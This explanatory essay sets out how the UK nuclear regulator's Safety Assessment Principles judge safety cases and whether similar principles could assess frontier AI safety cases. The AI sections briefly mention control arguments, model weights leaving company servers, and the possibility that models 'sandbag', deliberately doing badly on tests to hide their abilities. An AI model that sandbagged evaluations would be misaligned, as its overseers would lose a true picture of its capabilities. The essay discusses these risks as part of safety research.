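# Judging AI safety cases by the UK nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles

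## What the nuclear Safety Assessment Principles are

The Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) are the published guidance that nuclear inspectors in Britain use to judge whether an operator's argument for safety is good enough. The inspectors work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent regulator of nuclear safety and security. The current text, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), covers subjects from the conduct of company directors to the ageing of graphite blocks. Some researchers now propose using something like it to judge the most capable AI systems. To understand the document, readers need to know how Britain regulates nuclear sites. The operator must argue that its own plant is safe, and the regulator must decide whether the argument holds.

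### Safety cases and who writes them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated context. People in the nuclear industry also use the term for the whole set of documents containing the argument. In ONR's *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors, the reasoning runs from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator has to show to be true with appropriate confidence. One example in the guide is that the fuel stays intact, and so keeps fission products from escaping, both in normal operation and in the faults one should anticipate. Fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, build up inside the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel, so an intact tube is the first barrier to their release.

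ONR leaves the example there, but one might continue it by arguing that the tubes fail only above a certain temperature, and that the cooling system keeps them below it even when one pump stops. The evidence would include laboratory tests in which engineers heated sample tubes until they burst, calculations of the temperature after a pump failure, a report comparing the computer code's results with measurements, and operating records from similar reactors. Laying out the reasoning this way helps a critic see which points to question. Perhaps the laboratory tested new tubes and the reactor's are old, or perhaps the second pump uses the same power supply as the first.

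Real safety cases contain many such claims, with broad ones resting on narrower ones, and the documents usually form a hierarchy under one overall report. ONR does not prescribe a notation and tells its inspectors not to insist on one. A case may cover a whole site, one building or a single modification to a piece of equipment, and it has to change as the plant does. It is largely a statement of intent at the early design stage, but the arguments and evidence should be complete by the time the plant operates.

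The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, writes the safety case. The dutyholder is usually the company that holds the nuclear site licence. It can hire consultants to do the analysis, but it cannot hand over the responsibility, and ONR expects it to understand the case well enough to use it to run the plant. The warning example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave, who chaired the independent review, found that operators at the aircraft's base did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed. ONR reprints for its inspectors his list of failings, which includes outsourcing a case to people who may never have seen the aircraft.

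ONR's inspectors then judge the dutyholder's claims, arguments and evidence, and they can visit the plant to see whether the documents describe it accurately.

### The law behind the safety case

Section 1 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a nuclear reactor, or certain other installations, without a nuclear site licence. Section 4 covers the licence's conditions, over which ONR has wide discretion. ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' overview of the regime.

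Licence condition 23 matters most here. Its first paragraph, quoted in full in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on the condition, applies to any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must "produce an adequate safety case to demonstrate the safety of that operation". It must also use the case to identify the limits and conditions that safety requires, which then become the plant's operating rules. In the fuel example, the argument depends on the tubes staying below some temperature, so that limit has to become a rule. Operators cannot easily observe conditions at the surface of a fuel tube, so ONR wants rules in terms of pressures and temperatures that they can readily measure. The licensee must keep within these rules at all times, so the safety case still governs daily work after ONR has read it.

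Condition 23 requires an "adequate" case but sets no numerical threshold for adequacy. Much of what "adequate" means comes from a more general law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Sections 2 and 3 oblige every employer to protect its employees and other people from risks to their health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". For nuclear risks, ONR expects the dutyholder to show in its safety case that it has met this duty.

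### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety engineers usually call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. It weighs the risk that a further safety measure would remove against the sacrifice the measure would take, in money, time or trouble. The dutyholder may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide from October 2025, summarises this as two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so?

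The word "grossly" means that a measure is still required even if it costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth. How much more is a matter of judgement, since no law or court has set a number. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's general workplace safety regulator), suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher.

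The size of the factor can decide whether a dutyholder must install a safety measure. Suppose an extra pump would lower the chance of a serious accident over the plant's remaining life by 1 in 10,000, and the accident would do £10 billion of harm. The expected benefit is £10 billion divided by 10,000, or £1 million. If the pump costs £3 million, three times the benefit, the dutyholder can leave it out under a factor of two but must install it under a factor of ten.

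ONR treats calculations like these as a supplement to a primarily qualitative test, and a cost-benefit analysis alone cannot demonstrate ALARP. A dutyholder can count profit lost while the plant is shut down for the work as a cost, but it cannot argue that it can't afford the work, because ONR holds rich and poor companies to the same standard.

For familiar risks, the dutyholder doesn't need to do the arithmetic. It adopts relevant good practice, meaning the established standards and controls that normally reduce the risk far enough in similar circumstances, and this is often sufficient. When a design is new, good practice is only a starting point, and the dutyholder has to make a fuller argument of its own.

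Critics have objected to the looseness of the test. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to a review of nuclear regulation, the UK government took up a taskforce's complaint that a culture of risk aversion had stretched ALARP beyond what was proportionate. The government promised to define gross disproportion in legislation and intended to finalise any changes before the end of 2026.

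ALARP is an example of goal-setting law, which sets an outcome and lets the dutyholder decide how to achieve it. Prescriptive law fixes a number or a method. For example, a prescriptive rule might specify how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be, and an inspector would then measure the wall. Under goal-setting law, the inspector asks why the dutyholder believes the wall is thick enough and whether a thicker one would have been reasonable. British nuclear law includes some prescriptive duties, such as fixed limits on radiation doses, but most of the licence conditions set goals.

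A rulebook is easier to enforce than goal-setting law, but it is not much use for a design its writers never imagined, and a company that has complied with it has little reason to look for further improvements. Goal-setting law is meant to keep the company looking. In his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen wanted safety case regimes to push people to think hard about how to reduce risks. The drawback of goal-setting law is that two competent inspectors can disagree about the same wall, and the company cannot tell beforehand which inspector it will get.

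### What the principles do

The primary purpose of the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), according to their introduction, is to give ONR inspectors a framework for consistent judgements. The SAPs cover nuclear safety, radiation protection and radioactive waste, and leave out ordinary industrial hazards unless these directly affect nuclear safety or waste. Each principle is a sentence or two in a box, with a code such as SC.4 or EKP.3, and most come with numbered paragraphs of guidance on how to apply them.

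Inspectors treat the principles as a reference set and pick those that fit the facility and the decision at hand. Principles for reactors do not apply to a fuel factory, and a small modification calls for only a few principles. A plant does not have to satisfy every principle that does apply. ONR mostly writes "should" because a dutyholder needs to meet the principles themselves only so far as is reasonably practicable, and it tells inspectors to put the overall balance of safety ahead of a score on each principle.

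Most of the document is guidance with no legal force of its own, though it can be mandatory where it refers to a legal requirement. ONR says on its website that the principles are neither intended nor sufficient for use as design or operational standards, and connects this with the non-prescriptive nature of the British system.

A dutyholder may also depart from the expected approach altogether. Inspectors should consider such a case on its merits, but the dutyholder has to show that the outcome is equivalent to what the principles would have produced. If the departure is substantial, inspectors should advise the company to discuss its method with ONR beforehand, and ONR may examine the demonstration in greater depth. The extra work and scrutiny give a company in a hurry a reason to follow the expected approach, and if every company does so, the guidance begins to function as a set of rules.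 The UK government evidently thinks this has happened to some extent, since it wants to cut back guidance that goes further than the legal duties and have what remains serve as "a flexible tool, not a checklist".

The technical assessment guides sit below the principles, and each helps inspectors apply them to one subject in more detail. They include the guides to safety cases and to ALARP, as well as guides to subjects such as operating limits and the management of contractors. They also refer inspectors to outside standards that ONR accepts as good practice, especially those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the association of Western European nuclear regulators.

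### The 2014 edition and its predecessors

The edition in use dates from 2014, with a light revision in January 2020 that corrected typographical errors and updated references to the law. It runs to about 225 pages and opens with eight fundamental principles. These have a firmer standing than the rest. They reflect UK law and accepted international practice, and for that reason ONR words them with "must". In paraphrase:

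- **FP.1:** The prime responsibility for safety rests with the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity.
- **FP.2:** Organisations must establish and sustain effective leadership and management for safety.
- **FP.3:** Protection must provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable.
- **FP.4:** Dutyholders must demonstrate, through comprehensive and systematic assessment, that they understand and control the hazards.
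- **FP.5:** No individual may bear an unacceptable risk of harm.
- **FP.6:** Dutyholders must take all reasonably practicable steps to prevent and mitigate accidents.
- **FP.7:** There must be arrangements for emergency preparedness and response.
- **FP.8:** People now and in the future must have adequate protection against radiation risks.

ONR took seven of these from the IAEA's ten fundamental principles, leaving out three on matters such as the role of government. It added FP.4, on safety assessment, as a principle in its own right, which suits a system that depends on the safety case. FP.3 restates the ALARP duty.

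Hardly anything in the eight fundamental principles is specific to reactors, apart from the word "radiation". Much of the next two sections, on leadership and on the assessment of safety cases, is just as general. These three sections fill 17 pages. The engineering principles fill 92, about two fifths of the document, and much of that covers specific subjects such as pressure systems, the integrity of metal components, civil engineering, heat transport, and control and instrumentation. Graphite reactor cores have their own section because Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors that use graphite to slow down neutrons. The remaining sections cover siting, radiation protection, fault analysis, numerical targets for dose and risk, emergencies, radioactive waste, decommissioning and contaminated land.

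The first version of the principles appeared in 1979, and others followed in 1983, 1988, 1992 and 2006. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan prompted the 2014 edition. The UK's Chief Nuclear Inspector reported on the accident's lessons for the British industry and found no significant gaps in the 2006 principles, but still recommended a review (ONR, 2014). Because he was the regulator's own chief inspector, his finding counts for less than an outsider's would have. The review also brought the principles into line with newer international standards, and kept the 2006 numbering so that people could still navigate the document. A further revision is under way, with the final text due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

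The document appeals to people who work on AI safety cases because it is a published standard for those who judge a safety case as well as those who submit one.

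## How an inspector judges a nuclear safety case

An assessment usually begins when a dutyholder sends ONR a safety case for something it wants to do, such as starting up a new plant or modifying an old one. ONR's principles and guides suggest a natural order for the inspector's steps, though ONR does not fix one. Inspectors still work from the 2014 edition of the principles. The draft replacement, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), would change what the inspector does at some steps.

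### Choosing what to examine

The inspector first picks the principles that apply. For a new pump in an existing cooling system, these might be the ones on fault analysis, reliability, ageing and maintenance, while those on siting would hardly matter.

In the 2014 edition, ONR has its inspectors sample safety cases instead of checking every part of every one. The size of the sample depends on the hazards and risks of the activity, its novelty and uncertainty, recent events at the plant or similar ones, and how far ONR trusts the company's leadership and its process for producing safety cases. Trust reduces the inspector's work, but an inspector who trusts a company too much will check fewer of the places where the mistake might show.

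Sampling is part of the graded approach, the rule that the depth of a safety demonstration should grow with the hazard and the risk. A hazard is anything capable of causing harm, and the risk is the chance that the harm happens. A reactor needs a far more rigorous case than a store of slightly contaminated overalls. Where the hazard is high or the risk is poorly understood, ONR may concentrate on the hazard, giving more weight to what an accident would do and less to the company's estimate of how unlikely it is. A company that cannot show that a radiological hazard is absent has to assume that one of an appropriate size is present.

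### Checking ownership and purpose

The inspector then asks who owns the case and what they use it for. ONR expects the owners to be people in the company who are directly responsible for safety. The operators and maintenance staff who will use the case should have helped to prepare it. An inspector might test this by asking a shift supervisor why the temperature limit is set where it is.

The case should also have informed the company's decisions. ONR warns against using one to justify a design or business decision the company has already made.

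The 2014 edition also treats producing a safety case as a process that can fail. If a company claims that a system is highly unlikely to break down, the process behind the claim has to be correspondingly reliable. ONR names several pressures that can damage many parts of a case at once, including limited resources, tight schedules, commercial pressure and incentive schemes. It wants the case reviewed by people who had no part in writing it, and extra protection for the quality of the case when deadlines are close. The 2026 draft keeps independent review, but its version of this principle omits the comparison with high-reliability engineering and the list of pressures.

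### The nine qualities

Under the 2014 edition, a case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". ONR's June 2026 guide to safety cases expands this to nine qualities, which the draft principles repeat. The table paraphrases some of the symptoms of failure that the guide draws from past experience.

| Quality | What the inspector looks for | A symptom of failure |
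| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | The case matches the plant, people and processes as they are now | It leaves out the combined effect of many modifications |
| Usable | Its users can find it, follow it and understand it | Readers lose the trail from claim to evidence |
| Complete | It covers all operating modes, faults, hazards and safety measures | The writers bolted on the ALARP argument after the decisions |
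| Evidential | Evidence that others can verify supports the claims | Expert judgement fills the gaps, and nobody has challenged it |
| Robust | The plant follows sound safety principles, such as having several independent barriers | Probability arguments make up for weak engineering |
| Integrated | The case covers the plant's dependence on other facilities and services | It relies on an outside power supply without enough evidence |
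| Balanced | Weaknesses and uncertainties appear as openly as strengths | Easily fixed shortfalls go into an action plan with vague dates |
| Forward-thinking | The case looks ahead to ageing, waste and dismantling | An old plant's case still describes it as built |
| Implementable | The limits, maintenance and training that safety requires are clear | These requirements lie scattered through the text |

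In the fuel example, tests on new tubes do not support a claim about old ones, so the case falls short on evidence and on ageing. If both pumps share a power supply that is missing from the case, the case is neither complete nor integrated. Balance is probably the hardest quality for a company to achieve, because the company has to tell its regulator where its own argument is weak. ONR wants companies to state potential weaknesses clearly, for example in the summary or main conclusions.

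### Fault analysis and uncertainty

Much of the technical work is in the fault analysis, which covers what can go wrong. The dutyholder lists every initiating fault, meaning any equipment failure, human error, fire, flood or other event that could start a sequence ending in a significant radiation dose. It then analyses these faults using up to three methods.

Design basis analysis tests whether the plant can tolerate the faults that its designers should plan for. It generally covers plant faults with a frequency above about 1 in 100,000 a year, if the dose without any safety measures would exceed a set level. For each fault, the analyst also assumes that one safety measure fails in the worst place, that other equipment is out for maintenance in the worst combination the rules permit, and that the plant starts from the worst permitted state. At least one barrier to the release of radioactive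 material should still hold.

Suppose the pump cooling the fuel stops. If the rules let engineers dismantle one standby pump for maintenance while the reactor is running, and another standby then fails to start, the plant needs a third. The company can install a third, or it can manage with two by adopting an operating rule that forbids such maintenance while the reactor is running.

Probabilistic safety analysis estimates how often each sequence of failures would happen, including sequences in which several safety measures fail, and combines the results into an overall risk. It uses best estimates rather than the deliberately pessimistic ones used in design basis analysis. ONR expects it for power reactors and other complex plants, where it can reveal that a plant depends too heavily on one component.

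Severe accident analysis starts from a plant that is already badly damaged and looks for ways to limit the harm. For the worst accidents, ONR expects "practical elimination", which means the dutyholder must show that the accident is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. Under the 2014 edition, a low calculated probability is not enough by itself to show this.

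Engineers have little or no experience of many of these accidents, so the inspector also looks at how the dutyholder has handled uncertainty. The dutyholder can choose pessimistic assumptions, which engineers call conservatism, or vary its assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. A small change in an assumption should not cause a disproportionate increase in the dose, a problem known as a cliff edge. Where possible, the dutyholder should compare its computer models with experiments or operating experience, and it needs to justify using data outside the range of the tests. Too much pessimism is also a defect, because it can mislead managers about which risks need their attention.

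### Good practice before numbers

The inspector compares the plant's protection with relevant good practice before giving weight to any calculated risk. ONR calls good practice "of prime importance" and says that plants which meet it generally have risks that are at least tolerable. That claim rests on the regulator's experience, not on measurement. The order still makes sense because a risk calculation depends on which failures the analysts listed, and an engineering standard may reflect breakdowns that no analyst had predicted.

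Numerical estimates are also easy to adjust. ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining the data to bring an estimate just below a target, because this doesn't make the plant any safer. It wants inspectors to take a pessimistic view of any estimate that only just meets a target, and it does not accept the use of cost-benefit analysis to undermine established good practice.

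### What the numerical levels do

ONR sets two levels for most kinds of dose and risk. It considers the risk unacceptable above the higher level, the basic safety level. Below the lower level, called the basic safety objective in the 2014 edition and the regulatory focus level in the 2026 draft, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Between the two, they press the dutyholder to show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable.

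For members of the public, the basic safety level for radiation dose in normal operation is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, which is also the legal limit. ONR puts the risk of death from that dose at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The lower level is 0.02 mSv in the 2014 edition and 0.1 mSv in the draft.

Suppose a company plans a waste store that would give its nearest neighbour 0.05 mSv a year, all of it from direct radiation through the walls. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as radiation protection normally assumes, the neighbour's risk of death is about 1 in 400,000 a year. The dose is well within the legal limit but above the 2014 objective, so the inspector would ask whether thicker walls were reasonably practicable. Under the draft, the same dose is below the focus level, so the inspector would check that the estimate was credible and the argument behind it sound, but should not ask for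 thicker walls.

The company's legal duty is the same in both cases. If thicker walls would cost little relative to the dose they prevented, the company would still have to build them, though under the draft no inspector would press it to.

The permitted frequency of an accident falls as the dose rises. For accidents at one facility that would give someone off the site between 1 and 10 mSv, the 2014 edition sets a basic safety level of once in 10 years and an objective of once in 1,000 years. For doses above 1,000 mSv, the figures are once in 10,000 years and once in a million years.

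A separate target covers accidents that kill 100 or more people, whether immediately or eventually. For the total frequency of such accidents at a site, the basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million a year. The draft keeps both numbers. Under the 2014 edition, analysts count deaths in the UK over 100 years, and ONR expects most of them to come from very low doses to very large populations. The same levels apply whether an accident kills 100 people or 100,000. ONR uses the target as a stand-in for wider harm to society, such as environmental damage and clean-up costs, and the dutyholder's ALARP argument must also cover these effects.

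### The decision

Finally, the inspector judges whether the whole case shows that risks are ALARP. The case should record every option the company considered and show that each rejected option was either less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate in cost. Companies sometimes argue that an old plant will close too soon for an improvement to be worthwhile. Under the 2014 edition, that argument can succeed only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. Otherwise, the inspector normally assumes at least ten more years of operation.

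If the case is adequate, ONR can let the work go ahead. On large projects it may set hold points, where it wants confidence in the safety case before the next stage begins. If the case falls short, the inspector can seek more evidence or improvements to the plant. ONR can also watch a site more closely without taking formal action. It has put EDF's Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" for safety, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), a repost of a *New Civil Engineer* article.

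The next step is formal enforcement. When a plant exceeds a basic safety level, the inspector should consider shutting it down or restricting its operation. The plant may keep running only if the company can show that no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable in the short term, and the inspector should then obtain a plan for reducing it later.

A favourable decision also does not last indefinitely. The company has to review its safety case, normally at least every ten years, and compare the plant with current standards.

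### How safety cases fail

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave endorsed a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. ONR reprints the list for its inspectors. In paraphrase:

- The apologetic safety case: the writers make excuses for a known weakness because a redesign would be too expensive or politically unwelcome.
- The document-centric view: the company sets out to produce a document and loses sight of the argument. Kelly considered this the biggest trap.
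- The approximation to the truth: a diagram shows that engineers have dealt with every hazard, while the hazard log behind it is less reassuring.
- The prescriptive safety case: routine detail piles up and looks impressive, but never amounts to an argument.
- Safety case shelf-ware: nobody opens the case again after its completion.
- The imbalance of skills: the company has people who can build an argument and too few who can attack one.
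- The illusion of pictures: colourful linked diagrams make everyone more confident than the reasoning justifies.

The Nimrod case was shelf-ware, since staff could get full access to it from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave also criticised cases whose writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He found that auditors tended to check the process and neglect the substance. An inspector who only ticked off the nine qualities would repeat the auditors' mistake. The best protection is to trace individual claims to their evidence and then inspect the plant.

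Haddon-Cave also complained about length. He thought that some safety cases were long in order to justify an invoice, and that they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, also reported that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity. According to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an ONR article reposted by nuclear-news, the Taskforce's central finding was that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Haddon-Cave worried mainly that paperwork hid danger, while the Taskforce was more concerned with proportion. A shorter case could address both concerns if the cuts remove repetition and keep the unfavourable evidence.

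### The 2026 reforms

ONR responded with the June 2026 guide, which replaced two older guides. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the regulator wants cases to be practical documents that companies use to run their plants. The guide removes repetition, but ONR says it does not fundamentally change the standards expected of a safety case. The one exception is that companies should now disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a case, and oversee the results.

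The principles themselves are changing more. ONR began reviewing them in September 2025, two months before the Taskforce reported, and planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). It held a public consultation from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and moved publication to December. The final edition had not appeared by 5 December 2026, so the figures here come from the consultation draft.

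The draft is about half as long as the 2014 edition. It replaces the section on graphite cores with general principles about materials, and moves the graded approach and practical elimination into a short set of key principles. ONR now calls "numerical targets" "risk indicators" because it does not want companies to treat its levels as goals. The basic safety levels do not change, but some of the lower levels rise. The lower level for yearly public dose and two for people on the site rise fivefold, and the one for public dose from design basis faults rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv.

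In its consultation document, ONR (2026) argues that doses below the new levels are too small to deserve an inspector's time. It says it considered the likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately anyone can measure them. The argument has force, because inspectors who look into a hundredth of a millisievert have less time for a decaying building full of old waste. The government also wants faster and cheaper nuclear construction. As set out in its response to the Taskforce, it is giving ONR a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals.

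However, the new public level does not fit well with the rest of the draft. ONR describes the focus level as the boundary of "broadly acceptable" risk, which it puts at 1 in a million a year. By ONR's own conversion from dose to risk, the old level of 0.02 mSv matches that figure exactly, while the new level of 0.1 mSv comes to about 1 in 200,000, five times higher. That risk is still small, and ONR may have good practical grounds for ignoring it, but it needs to explain the difference.

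Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to the whole programme. According to nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government's drive for deregulation rests on assumption instead of evidence and plays down safety risks. They suggest that pressure to sustain Britain's submarine industry is driving the policy. Their criticism concerns national policy and does not show that any particular principle in the draft is unsafe.

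Other critics think reform is too slow. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications the government had promised, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. The delay matters for the principles because ONR intends to update its risk framework again once a government panel on tolerable risk has reported. The levels in the December edition may therefore not last long.

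## Who has proposed similar principles for AI, and who would apply them

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, briefly named the nuclear principles as a precedent for AI in a 2024 online discussion, while defending a report he had written with three colleagues. The report contains more guidance than his comments on how to judge an AI safety case.

### What Clymer's report recommends

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the people who monitor them. It then names the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the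 company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the whole system into smaller parts. It then asks how each part could cause one of these outcomes, first alone and then in combination with others.

The developer can answer with four kinds of argument. An inability argument holds that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument holds that the AI could not cause it with the present safeguards. A trustworthiness argument holds that the AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have already earned credibility. According to the paper, developers are likely to rely on these roughly in that order as AI becomes more powerful. The paper rates sixteen example arguments for practicality, for the confidence each could give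 and for whether it would still work on very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

The paper makes five recommendations to regulators and companies that review safety cases. Reviewers should require worse outcomes to be less likely, as ONR does with accidents. Auditors should keep checking a case after approval and revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines it. Reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that they consider both sides, as in a trial. Institutions should publish "soft guidelines", like ONR's principles, on how they will assess safety cases. They should also turn safety cases into hard standards where appropriate.

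### The 2024 exchange

According to the report, earlier calls for developers to provide safety evidence were vague. In the online discussion, a commenter who had published on safety cases defended the vagueness, arguing that nobody can list the requirements for all AI systems in advance because engineers find the relevant hazards by studying a particular system.

Clymer answered that some industries still have fairly detailed guidelines on how reviewers assess safety cases and how companies should analyse hazards, and gave ONR's Safety Assessment Principles as an example. He did not think anything like them existed for risks from advanced AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

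The commenter then distinguished a technology in general, such as nuclear fission or large language models, from a specific use of it, such as in a power station or in customer service. As the commenter understood it, engineers write safety cases only for specific uses, and the nuclear principles also assess specific uses. The commenter was therefore not surprised that Clymer had found no equivalent for AI agents in general, and pointed him to narrower standards such as UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles. Clymer replied that this made sense.

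He may have conceded too much, because a developer of frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the most capable that exist) wants to release a particular model on particular terms. Nobody could judge whether AI in general is safe, just as ONR could not license fission in general. Clymer and colleagues had already limited each safety case to a stated system, setting and period, with a fresh assessment if the developer wants to extend the period.

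Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper they wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They say explicitly that a frontier AI safety case need not cover just one use. Who can use the model, and in what ways, matters most. A case might cover a model that anyone with a free account can use online, but not the same model once the developer has published its weights. ONR's principles do not assume a single use either, since inspectors apply the same principles to reactors, fuel factories and waste stores.

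The objection is still partly valid. A power station does one job, so its engineers can try to list every fault that might start an accident. Buhl and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model that millions of people use as they please. They accept that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead.

The UK government also wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). This works for a customer service chatbot that gives bad advice about refunds, but less well for other dangers. If the model behind the chatbot could also help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator of customer service would have no reason to look for that ability, and the company running the chatbot probably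 could not test for it.

### Who reviews, and with what skills

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer produces the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide, for example, whether to release the model. Inside a company, these roles could go to a safety case team, a separate review team and the senior managers. A regulator can both review and decide, as ONR does.

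The paper argues that safety cases suit frontier AI better than fixed rules do, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and the few companies involved can afford the work. It also lists drawbacks. Reviewers have to use their judgement, which leaves room for inconsistency and favouritism. A regulator may come to depend on companies for its knowledge of safety practices. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the regulator is reviewing well, because the cases are long, technical and partly secret. Among other remedies, the paper suggests that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases. It also recommends review guidelines to help reviewers spot common mistakes, and one of its four examples is a 2014 ONR document, presumably the Safety Assessment Principles.

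Guidelines need people who can apply them, and the authors consider finding those people an unsolved problem. A review body needs experts in both frontier AI and risk assessment, enough time to examine a case in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. A government may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract these experts. When a company reviews its own case, an ethics board is fairly independent but has less time and less practical knowledge of the models, while an internal safety team knows the models but answers to the company.

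The paper draws on the Nimrod review and other sources to warn that errors and confirmation bias can spoil a safety case when the reviewer is weak. It recommends starting with a provisional body that only comments on cases, and giving it power over decisions once it has had practice. It also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners, who are hardly neutral, mostly believe they do.

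### The AI Security Institute's work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024. Its work overlaps with GovAI's. Marie Buhl, the lead author of the GovAI paper, is also the first author of an AISI article on safety cases. She and Jonas Schuett of GovAI worked with AISI's Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving on a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

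*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process much like GovAI's. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which attacks it and then either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. For now, Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful for decisions within companies.

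AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier AI system is safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case. Researchers have not settled how to word the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in an argument, or how far the result of one evaluation applies elsewhere. They also don't know whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test to hide what they can do. In response, AISI writes sketches, which are its best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and templates that developers can fill in.

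Sketches and templates mainly help people writing safety cases. A reviewer can get questions from them, but still needs to know how much evidence is enough and what to do when a case falls short. ONR's principles and guides help inspectors a good deal with both, but neither the GovAI paper nor the AISI article contains a set of assessment principles.

### The safety engineers' criticism

Some safety specialists think AI researchers have misread what a safety case is for. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that Clymer's report and the GovAI paper both justify safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power. The three argue that this record does not support safety cases for AI if researchers borrow the name without the methods. They work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly drew up his list of traps.

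Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Most begin after training, and the argument for release is that tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and a bird-strike test is only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the system is retired. It would cover decisions such as whether to change the training data to limit what a model learns about chemical and biological weapons. ONR also wants a nuclear plant's safety case to span the plant's whole life.

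Some of the AI work already addresses this complaint. GovAI's Buhl and colleagues tell developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. The York authors acknowledge this advice but find it brief. Their criticism fits Clymer's report better, since that report concentrates on the decision to deploy, though it also calls for monitoring afterwards.

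Feakins and colleagues also object to two of Clymer's recommendations, hard standards and risk cases. They say hard standards conflict with the flexibility that is the point of a safety case. Yet they also want industry standards for AI like those for cars, and British nuclear law has fixed dose limits alongside its safety cases, so this disagreement is probably small. On risk cases, they report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and that its originators meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them. AI researchers should know this history before they cite other industries as a precedent. A second document by a critic could still be useful, because one of Kelly's traps is a shortage of people who can attack an argument, and asking someone to write the opposing case is one way to find them.

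The York authors are more persuasive about organisations. They read a paper by AISI's Hilton and others as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. ONR would agree, since leadership and management for safety is the second of its eight fundamental principles.

Their use of ALARP is less convincing. They note that if human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else, and they suggest ALARP as a way to ease the problem. But under ALARP, a company can stop adding safeguards only when the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability is worth any price, so the company could never stop. A reviewer would need either a finite figure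 for the harm or a separate ceiling on its probability.

In most safety-critical industries, regulations and standards settle questions of this kind, and companies derive their detailed safety requirements from them. Feakins and colleagues say frontier AI does not yet have such a framework, though work on one is under way.

### Who would judge

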